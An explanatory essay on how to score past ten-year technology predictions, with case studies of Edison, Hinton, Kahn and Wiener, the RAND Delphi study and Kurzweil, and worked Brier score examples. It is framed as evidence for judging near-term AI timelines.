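# The track record of ten-year technology predictions and what it implies for near-term AI timelines

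## What a ten-year technology prediction claims and how it is scored

A ten-year technology prediction is a statement about what a technology will do roughly a decade later. Inventors, engineers, company heads and scholars have made such predictions for more than a century, about schools, hospitals, jobs and, more recently, AI. Many of the most discussed ones today concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although definitions differ. Nobody can check a predicted date for AGI before it comes, but older predictions have passed their dates, and their record is some of the best evidence on how far to trust the new ones. That record needs careful reading because one short statement can contain several predictions and a simple count of successes can mislead.

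### One prediction, three claims

In a July 1913 interview, Thomas Edison made three kinds of claim about film in education. He said it was possible "to teach every branch of human knowledge with the motion picture". This is a capability claim, which concerns what is technically possible or what performance a technology will reach. He said books "will soon be obsolete in the public schools", which is an adoption claim, about how many people or institutions will use a technology. He also said the school system would be "completely changed inside of ten years". This is an effect claim, which predicts that a technology will change some outcome, such as schooling, life expectancy, employment or output. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025), a collection of his statements, traces the interview to the New York Dramatic Mirror of 9 July, and a newspaper article of the time, *Edison Peers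 Into the Future of the Film*, contains the same words.

Only the effect claim has a date. Its forecast horizon, the time between making a prediction and the date it names, is ten years, so its deadline was July 1923. In February 1925 Edison conceded to Collier's magazine that the camera had so far been used mainly for entertainment and commerce. He still held that film could teach, and he attributed the failure to a lack of adoption, blaming educators who "failed to respond". He then predicted that textbooks would be as obsolete as the horse and carriage within another ten years.

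How to grade a much more recent prediction depends on the same distinction. On 24 November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, said that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" (quoted in Kawthalkar, *Should I have become a radiologist?*). He added that people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction from the recommendation, and the prediction is a claim about capability.

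Much of the later grading concerns jobs instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compares the prediction with the average radiologist's salary in 2025, which was $571,000. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, cite a 55% rise in radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic over the decade, and contrast it with iKang, a Chinese chain of preventive medicine clinics that reduced its number of radiologists after it gave the first reading of images to AI. These figures help score an effect claim, though the result depends on the employer, and they don't show whether software reads scans better than people do. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist interviewed for Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, says AI reads emergency chest and bone images at close to the level of a general radiologist or emergency doctor, but less well than a radiologist who specialises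 in them. The capability claim therefore looks partly right but late, and the job losses that people inferred from it have mostly not happened.

### What makes a prediction checkable

A checkable prediction has a date, a threshold, a source of truth and a stated confidence. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, gives examples of forecasts with and without these features. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 included no accuracy figure to define "reliable". Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and the decade in which it comes true depends on whether wide access means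 thousands, millions or billions of users.

A precise number still needs somebody to measure it. In 1967 a forecaster expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who went back to check found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people of 15 and over. (Obstacles of this sort come up constantly in large collections of old forecasts.)

Forecasters most often leave out how confident they are. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance and badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Words such as "likely" are not precise enough, because people use them for very different probabilities. Edison gave only a date. Hinton gave a date and a loose threshold ("better", with no task named), and expressed his confidence with the words "completely obvious".

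### Hit rates, and why they need a baseline

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of checkable predictions that came true within the allowed time. The scorer chooses a tolerance window, which sets how early or late an event can come and still count as a hit. Hinton's case shows how much the allowed time can vary. Five years from November 2016 ends in November 2021, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the claim as five years "or 10 at most", which moves the deadline to November 2026. A wide window raises the hit rate without improving the forecasts, so the scorer should set the window before looking at the outcomes.

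The larger problem with hit rates is that when an event is rare, a forecaster can score highly by always predicting that it won't happen. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs an early example. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 2,708 (96.6%) were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

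Tornadoes struck on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions. That frequency, 1.8%, is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The cases used to calculate it (here, districts in the spring of 1884) are the reference class, and a different class would probably give a different rate. When the base rate is very low, a constant "no" is nearly always right, but it never warns of an event. Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms.

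Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the hits expected from luck alone, and Finley scored 0.216 out of 1 on it. On another measure, proposed by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, the same forecasts scored 0.523. Finley's forecasts therefore showed real skill, but how much depends on the measure and can't be judged from the 96.6% figure.

If technologies seldom transform an industry within ten years, a sceptic who always answers "not within ten years" will usually be right but will miss every transformation that does happen. A forecaster who never issues a tornado warning would have a similar record.

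### The Brier score

Forecasts that come with probabilities allow a better measure. The usual one goes back to a paper by a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For each forecast, take the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap between them, then average over all N forecasts:

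Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so on yes-or-no questions its values are twice as large. Published scores use both versions.)

Suppose that a forecaster makes five ten-year claims about new technologies, and that one of the five comes true:

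| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.61, and a fifth of that is 0.122. Most of the damage comes from claim E.

Forecasters can expect the lowest penalty under this rule when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

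Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it is greatest when half of the events occur. To compute the parts, group the forecasts by stated probability. Write nₖ for the number of forecasts in a group, pₖ for their stated probability, fₖ for the share of them that came true, and b for the base rate over all the forecasts. Then:

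- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − b)²
- uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

In the example, b is 0.2. None of the three claims at 10% came true, and one of the two at 70% did, so the observed shares are 0 and 0.5. The calibration error is 0.6 × (0 − 0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.006 + 0.016 = 0.022. Resolution is 0.6 × (0 − 0.2)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total is 0.022 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.122, the same value as before.

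The split becomes useful when several people answer the same five questions. In the table below, a forecast counts as a hit if the forecaster gave the higher probability to what happened.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original forecaster (10% and 70%) | 80% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.122 |
| Same ranking, stated as certainty (0% and 100%) | 80% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
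| "Nothing will change" (0% for all) | 80% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Base rate (20% for all) | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

All four have the same hit rate. The overconfident forecaster knows which claims were more likely but loses that advantage by claiming certainty. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which claims are more likely. In practice, this forecaster would also have to estimate the 20% beforehand from some reference class.

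Five forecasts are far too few to judge a real person, and the parts of the score have another weakness when the questions are unrelated. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the base rate then depends on which answer happens to be listed first. In the toy example, rewording claim A as "A will not happen", at 90%, leaves the Brier score at 0.122 but raises resolution from 0.06 to 0.14 and uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.24, even though the forecast is equivalent. Comparing total scores on identical questions is safer.

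### Two simple baselines, and two directions of error

A prediction's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a simple method would have scored. One such method, the no-change baseline, assumes that the new technology will not arrive or that the measured quantity will stay the same. Another, trend extrapolation, assumes that the quantity will keep changing at its past rate. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, or about 1.8% a year. To judge whether this forecast took any insight, we would need to compare it with a projection using the growth rate of the preceding years.

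The choice of baseline can substantially change how good a forecast looks. Siegert tested a climate model's forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of clear warming, using a score related to the Brier score but designed for quantities. The model's error was 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.22 for a forecast based on temperatures from the whole period and 0.18 for one that used the previous summer's temperature. The model's advantage over the second baseline was about half its advantage over the first. The same caution applies to predictions about steadily improving technologies, because they can easily beat a baseline that assumes no change.

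Predictions can be too late as well as too early. A forecaster who expects a machine to pass some test in 2040 is off by 14 years if it passes in 2026, the same error as expecting 2026 when it passes in 2040. The wording affects the score, because an event in 2026 fulfils a prediction of "by 2040" but contradicts one of "around 2040". Scoring probabilities also penalizes undue caution, so a person who gave an event a 10% chance receives a penalty of 0.81 when it happens. A prediction can also get the date right but greatly underestimate the effect.

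A prediction is probably easier to overlook when the technology arrives early, because the predicted date is still years away and few people have a reason to look the prediction up. If the technology fails to appear, journalists can check the prediction when its deadline arrives, as they did with Hinton's in 2026.

### How the case histories are chosen

The case histories in later sections cover predictions about the human body, work and the economy, and thinking machines. Each prediction has a named source, a date, a horizon of roughly ten years (twenty at most) and a checkable outcome. Successes and underestimates qualify on the same terms as failures. These criteria are meant to counter a habit that Muehlhauser found in most arguments about long-range forecasting, where writers list a few prescient forecasts or a few embarrassing ones depending on whether they think such forecasting is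 feasible.

Cases chosen this way can show how predictions go wrong, for instance when a capability arrives but is not adopted. But we cannot calculate a hit rate from them, because people remember predictions that were spectacular, funny or made by someone famous and forget the dull ones, such as a correct guess that a machine would get somewhat cheaper. Nobody knows how many predictions have been forgotten for each one remembered, or how many of the forgotten ones came true.

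Predictions can also change as people repeat them. Edison's best-known statement on film in schools, from 1922, says that film will largely replace textbooks "in a few years". According to *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions*, this version turns up more often than any other, especially since the historian Larry Cuban put it at the head of a chapter in 1986. The 1913 statement would have been far easier to score because it set a ten-year limit. In *Edison Tried It, Too*, William Jamison, who had worked with Edison on film, complained that people had twisted Edison's words about textbooks into a forecast that film would replace the teacher in ten years. Hinton's prediction has been changed in a similar way. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* says he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, but in the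 wording Kawthalkar gives, he predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists. Both retellings turn a claim about a tool into a claim about people losing their work, so a fair score has to be based on the original wording.

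## Large collections of forecasts scored after the fact

Remembered predictions can't give a hit rate, but a fixed set of documents can. A grader extracts every checkable forecast, looks up what happened and applies one rule to all of them. Several researchers have done this for technology, mostly with horizons well over ten years, and in most of their collections fewer than half of the forecasts came true. (The scored records of individual futurists and the collected predictions about AI have problems of their own and come later.)

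### American forecasts from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers the oldest forecasts in these collections. Wise compared what Americans of that period predicted about technology and its effects with what followed. Fewer than half of the predictions met even his lenient standard, which counted a prediction as a success if, by 1976, it had come true or was still "in the process of fulfilment".

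Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. This would make sense if a predicted effect requires that the device work, that people adopt it, and that they change their behaviour as the forecaster imagined, while a predicted capability requires only that the device work.

Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to forecasters' general technical knowledge and unrelated to their knowledge of the particular field. Predictions of no change were also about as accurate as predictions of change. This doesn't quite contradict the advantage of always answering "no", because people seldom write down that something will stay the same unless others expect it to change. The recorded predictions of no change were therefore probably about open questions.

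### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", a horizon of about 33 years.

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities grade the hundred items on the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each expert independently rated every item as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). An item passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 items passed.

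The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining were among the worst. The experts agreed most on plainly worded items and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

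Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communication were correct. In the other eight fields, the share was half or less. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a Bell Labs summary of the study, lists these as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defense, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, so a forecaster could ask what would become affordable if this continued, but had no similar trend to use for hibernation.

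Albright found this explanation after seeing the results, and one of the nine fields had to come first. The gap is large, however. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, examined a separate collection of forecasts, made in the 1990s, about the weapons and equipment that armies would have by 2020. They report an average accuracy of 0.76, with technologies for gathering and processing information scoring higher than those that act physically on a target. The 0.76 is hard to compare with Albright's 45% because each figure depends on its own grading rule, but the ordering of the two kinds of technology agrees with his.

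### How overconfident Kahn and Wiener were

A hit rate of 45% is worse the more confident the forecasters were, and Kahn and Wiener hinted at how confident they were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it had a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that "we would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

Suppose that this means they expected 90% to 95% of the items to come true. Giving every item the midpoint, 92.5%, and taking Albright's 45% as the outcome, the Brier score is:

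0.45 × (0.925 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.925 − 0)² = 0.003 + 0.471 ≈ 0.47

A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% for all hundred items would have scored 0.25. The result doesn't depend much on how strict Albright's experts were, because about 71 of the items would have had to come true for a forecaster who said 92.5% every time to match that score. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review in which untrained people answering general knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty were right 70% to 80% of the time when they claimed 90% confidence.

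He also suggests that Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90% to 95% of the items had "a great likelihood" of coming true, meaning something like 65% to 90%. Assigning 65% to every item on the list gives a Brier score of 0.29, and assigning 90% gives 0.45. On this reading they were less overconfident, but they still did worse than they would have by giving every item a 50% chance.

Muehlhauser leans towards the harsher reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If Kahn and Wiener thought every item on the first list was more likely than those on the second, they must have given each a probability above 83%. The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a loose phrase, and the book also says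 it was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

### Sixteen documents and one tolerance window

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), the largest study of long-range forecasts, graded forecasts on technology and many other subjects from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work and chose the documents, partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins's company, Bryce Space and Technology, had already studied some 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. In that earlier study, forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones, and forecasts based on quantitative information were the most accurate.

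For the new study, the company's researchers extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years. They considered 761 specific enough to check and established the outcome of 435. A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the window runs from 1997 to 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, they used that range.

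A written dictionary defined vague terms. "Few" meant three, "significant" meant more than 15%, and both "will" and "likely" meant that the forecaster expected the event. The dictionary also treated "by the year 2000" as a prediction for 2000 itself. If a 1970 forecast said an event would happen "by 2000" and it happened in 1985, the forecast was literally true but counts as a miss, because the window opens in 1991.

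In all, 152 of the 435 forecasts were hits, or 35%. The five methods with more than a handful of forecasts compare as follows:

| Method | Hits | Hit rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

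Quantitative trends did significantly better than expert sourcing (p = 0.0001) and scenarios. They also did better than models and qualitative trends, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Hit rates by subject were 41% for demographics, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, 31% for energy, about 30% for the environment and 18% for the economy. (The tables differ slightly, with 152 hits by method but 147 by subject.) The low rate for the economy loosely fits Wise's finding that effects are harder to predict than technologies, though a forecast of national product need not be about any technology. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general, so the subject may not fully explain the low rate.

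The hit rate barely changed with the horizon, and Mullins concludes that no time frame was more accurate than another. However, the window that counts as a hit grows from seven calendar years for a ten-year forecast to nineteen for a thirty-year forecast, which makes longer forecasts easier to get right by chance. The study's estimate for random guesses is based on the assumption that the event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon (36 years) and the largest error kept in the analysis (23 years). A ten-year forecast then has a 7/59, or 12%, chance of a lucky hit.

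| Horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Random-guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

Mullins averages the random rates over all horizons to get a single figure of 21%. The separate rates suggest that ten-year forecasts were nearly three times as accurate as random guesses, while forecasts of more than twenty years were only slightly better than guesses, if at all. This result is tentative because the ten-year group has only 47 forecasts, but it is more plausible than equal accuracy at every horizon.

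Mullins reports that all the methods, including expert sourcing, did better than an uninformed guess, but the statistical test could not show this. It assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence against that assumption, so failing to find such evidence does not show that a method is better. The four other methods in the first table clearly exceeded the 21% expected from guessing. Expert sourcing fell short of it, and significantly so in a version of the test in the appendix that keeps every forecast (p = 0.04).

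The researchers also concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. This conclusion also needs a qualification, because they could measure an error in years only when the event had happened. Of the 423 forecasts left after they removed 12 extreme cases, 236 had a date of occurrence, and the comparison excluded the rest. If a predicted invention has still not appeared, its forecaster was too early by an unknown number of years. Forecasters could therefore have been quite optimistic overall, even if their errors were balanced for the events that happened.

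### The 1964 RAND study behind the expert score

The 16% figure for expert sourcing rests almost entirely on a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Mullins's table of methods attributes all 61 expert-sourced forecasts to that study, though a footnote and another table imply that one came from elsewhere. We therefore can't tell from these data whether experts in general forecast badly or only this group did on these questions.

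The same caution applies to quantitative trend analysis, the method that scored best. It scored 68% in a NASA document on space, 42.5% in a United Nations report on urban population and 20% in a report on agriculture. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods, and something other than the method must account for it.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The aim was to let experts consider each other's arguments without the pressure of a meeting, where a persuasive or prominent person can sway the group. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention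 and weapons, and each panel answered four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart.

The science panel first listed inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the answers to 49 items and asked for the probability that each would arrive in successive periods. From these probabilities they calculated the year by which each expert gave an item a 50% chance of arriving, and reported the median year and the range containing the middle half of the answers. Some medians moved a long way between rounds. The median for the widespread use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer guessed that clearer wording had helped to narrow the range of answers, but they were even less certain that it explained the shifts in the medians. Greater agreement among the experts is not evidence that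 their forecasts had become more accurate.

Several of the predictions concerned the human body and mind. The science panel's median date for extending a person's intelligence by linking the brain directly to a computer was 2020, and the automation panel's was 2010. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 1990 to "never" on one panel and from 1985 to 2600 on the other. The science panel's medians for drugs that raise intelligence, and for chemicals that make the body grow new organs and limbs, lay between 2000 and 2020. None of these three predictions contributed to the 16%, because Mullins's data include no forecasts with horizons longer than 36 years, and therefore none from 1964 that were due after 2000.

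RAND's retrospective on the exercise, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), counts artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among the successes, and control of gravity and of ageing among the failures. Population, by contrast, grew faster than the experts expected. Their forecast implied about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the middle range of their panel's estimates lay entirely below a simple continuation of past growth.

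There is also reason to think that 16% is too harsh. Gordon and Helmer published even-odds dates, meaning that the event was as likely to come before the date as after it. They found that the middle half of the answers typically covered a span as long as the wait itself. For an event expected in 2000, that span was roughly 1988 to 2024, while a window of 30% on each side covers only 1989 to 2011. The grading therefore required more precision than the experts had, in effect, claimed.

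Mullins's researchers also recorded some forecasts differently from how the panels had made them. The science panel expected general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases in 1994, but the researchers used a summary passage about the world of 2000 and scored the forecast for that year. Another forecast, for 1984, concerned a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The researchers matched it to the bazooka of 1942 and recorded an error of 42 years, but the weapons panel's own list describes a different kind of weapon: cheap rockets with silent plastic projectiles lit by a match. Mullins acknowledges that the researchers had probably misread forecasts of this kind. The main statistical tests exclude this one as an extreme case, but it remains among the 61.

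### Why one book has two scores

Mullins also graded forecasts from *The Year 2000* and counted 12 of 32 as hits, or 37.5%, compared with Albright's 45%. The two graded different sets of predictions. Albright used the list of a hundred innovations, while Mullins's 32 include forecasts about population and the labour force.

Their deadlines also differed. Albright asked whether an innovation had arrived in the twentieth century. Mullins's window for a forecast made in 1967 about 2000 runs from about 1990 to 2010. If the innovation arrived in 1975, the forecast would be correct under Albright's rule but not Mullins's, and if it arrived in 2005, the forecast would be correct only under Mullins's. Finally, Albright averaged the opinions of eight people, whereas Mullins's researchers looked for a documented date.

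Three of the 20 misses are odd enough that a misreading seems likely. According to the grading, the predicted levels of population or labour force had been reached between 1965 and 1969, in one case before the book came out. Without these three, the hit rate is 12 of 29, or 41%. With so few forecasts, a couple of different decisions would close the rest of the gap.

### Why such studies teach less than they seem to

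Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy, found its results hard to learn from, partly because of problems that affect nearly all old forecasts, such as vague wording, missing records and unstated confidence. He is also unconvinced by the random-guess baseline. A guess spread evenly over 59 years is easy to beat when predicting the date a steadily growing population will pass a certain size. A fairer baseline would be a simple extrapolation made at the same time as the forecast, or a poll of educated people on the same questions, but neither exists for most of the documents in the study.

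Another problem is that an expert filling in a questionnaire in 1964 had little to lose by being careless about 2000. In many of the exercises, nobody seems to have planned to check the answers, and as far as Muehlhauser could find, neither the forecasters nor their funders ever returned to even the most prominent exercises. The forecasters also seldom competed on the same questions, so there is no way to identify the good forecasters.

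The comparison of methods is weakened most, because nobody assigned the methods to questions at random. Forecasters extrapolate trends for subjects that have them, such as urban population, and organisers use expert panels for subjects that don't, such as artificial life. The gap between 48% and 16% therefore reflects both the quality of the methods and the difficulty of the questions. To separate the two, researchers would have to apply several methods to the same questions.

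It is also unclear how far the old hit rates apply to today's forecasters. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff had practised calibration for hours and knew that a forecast should often start from a base rate. Muehlhauser has seen no evidence that Kahn and Wiener had any such training. People with this training might do better at the same horizon, but the best test would be experiments with many forecasts and several methods, and each experiment would take at least ten years.

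## The scored records of individual futurists

Large collections of predictions mix good forecasters with bad ones. Grading one person's predictions at a time could show whether some people forecast technology better than others, and what they do differently, but graders can disagree widely. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who later became a director of engineering at Google, rates his own predictions as 86% accurate, while another grader rates them as 7% accurate.

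### Four gradings of Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same book, so the total used to calculate the 86% is not fixed.

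To get a more independent measure, the researcher Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He recruited volunteers, mainly through LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine who graded statements rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

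The 7% comes from Dan Luu, a programmer who graded the predictions of several futurists in 2022. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% claim and linked to a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 if he included some doubtful items.

| Grader | Predictions | Due | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
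| Kurzweil | 147 | 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 | 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

Luu's figure covers a different set of predictions, many of which were due in 2019, a horizon of 20 years. Those did much worse. When Armstrong repeated his exercise for 2019, 52% of the volunteers' ratings were outright "false", and ratings on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. For the ten-year predictions alone, Armstrong's two figures are probably the best guide, although the main group gave only about three ratings per statement (506 in total, by Luu's count).

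### How one prediction can pass and fail

Kurzweil predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. He counts this as correct because such displays existed in 2009, some of them in the US Army, and he had never claimed that they would be common. Luu marked a similar prediction, about augmented-reality displays built into eyeglasses, as wrong. He points out that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few specialised users are enough, the prediction was true before Kurzweil published it. Luu has the better argument, since a prediction that only describes the present doesn't show foresight.

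Kurzweil also predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts phones in shirt pockets and music players pinned to blouses as examples. The nearest item on Luu's list describes computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers and failed the whole item because "and" joins the four sizes. A grader using Armstrong's scale could have called the item weakly true. Some of the disagreement arises because Wikipedia's paraphrase differs from Kurzweil's sentence.

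The dispute over translating telephones is about timing and quality. Kurzweil concedes that none were on sale in June 2009, but says that translation apps were popular by December. Luu says that speech translation was basically hopeless in 2010 and became somewhat usable only later, with deep learning. Kurzweil also argues that he made his predictions by decade, so one that came true only a few years late is "essentially correct". This is fairly close to Mullins's tolerance window, which would count a 1999 forecast for 2009 as correct if it came true by 2012, but Kurzweil chose his allowance after seeing the outcomes. The allowance adds only 12 predictions to his score, and without them he would still claim 78%. Most of the gap between his score and the volunteers' must therefore come from how generously he reads his own wording and how well he thinks the devices worked.

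The volunteers' scores depend on how Armstrong divided the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong listed this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Those marks give a hit rate of 50%, but the passage would be wrong if scored as a single prediction.

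Easy statements can raise a score in this way, and Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be safe ones. One was that there would be no global economic collapse. Another was that cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, would be widely used by 2019. Luu says their use just kept growing slowly, as it had before. According to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022), a reply to Luu on LessWrong, Armstrong's volunteers most often graded the implant prediction "true", but many chose "false" or "weakly false", presumably because they had different ideas of what "widely used" meant.

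### "More than a year every year"

Wikipedia's list left out one of Kurzweil's boldest ten-year predictions, which was about life expectancy. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially, that the rate of improvement itself increases, and that the human life span follows the same pattern. He wrote that life expectancy grew by a few days every year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks every year in the nineteenth, and "almost a half a year every year" by 2001. With advances in genomics, drug design and the cloning of organs, he predicted, "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years".

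This is an effect claim with a deadline of 2011. Kurzweil later explained that he meant remaining life expectancy, which makes the claim much stronger than it may sound. If medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year, a person's expected date of death moves away faster than the person approaches it. The forecast therefore amounted to unlimited life expectancy by 2011, which did not happen.

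The starting figure of half a year per year was already too high. Luu reports that life expectancy was growing by about 0.3 years per year worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and 0.1 among longer-lived groups. To go from half a year to a full year within a decade, the rate had to double. The table shows when each starting rate would reach one year per year if it doubled every ten years.

| Rate in 2001 (years gained per year) | Increase needed by 2011 | Year the rate would reach 1 |
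|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Kurzweil) | 2 times | 2011 |
| 0.3 (world) | 3.3 times | 2018 |
| 0.2 (United States) | 5 times | 2024 |
| 0.1 (longer-lived groups) | 10 times | 2034 |

Even if we accept the acceleration, rounding 0.2 up to 0.5 brings the date forward by about 13 years. The acceleration was the weaker assumption. Luu notes that life expectancy had risen roughly linearly, or slightly slower, since 1950, and that anyone plotting it in 2001 could have seen this. Much of the worldwide gain was also catch-up growth, as countries reduced the causes of unusually early death, so it is weak evidence of how far the longest lives can be extended.

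Kurzweil's own figures don't support a doubling in ten years either. An increase from two weeks to half a year over roughly a century is about 13-fold, or a doubling every 27 years. At that pace, even the inflated rate of half a year per year would not have reached one year per year until around 2028. The ten-year date therefore depended on new treatments speeding up the trend, and the trend was no evidence that they would. By 2010 Kurzweil was describing past medical progress as "linear, not exponential", and he expected the exponential phase to begin now that biology had become an information technology.

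Kurzweil also kept postponing the date. In 2001 he put it ten years away, and by 2016, according to Luu, he expected it in 2029, 13 years away.

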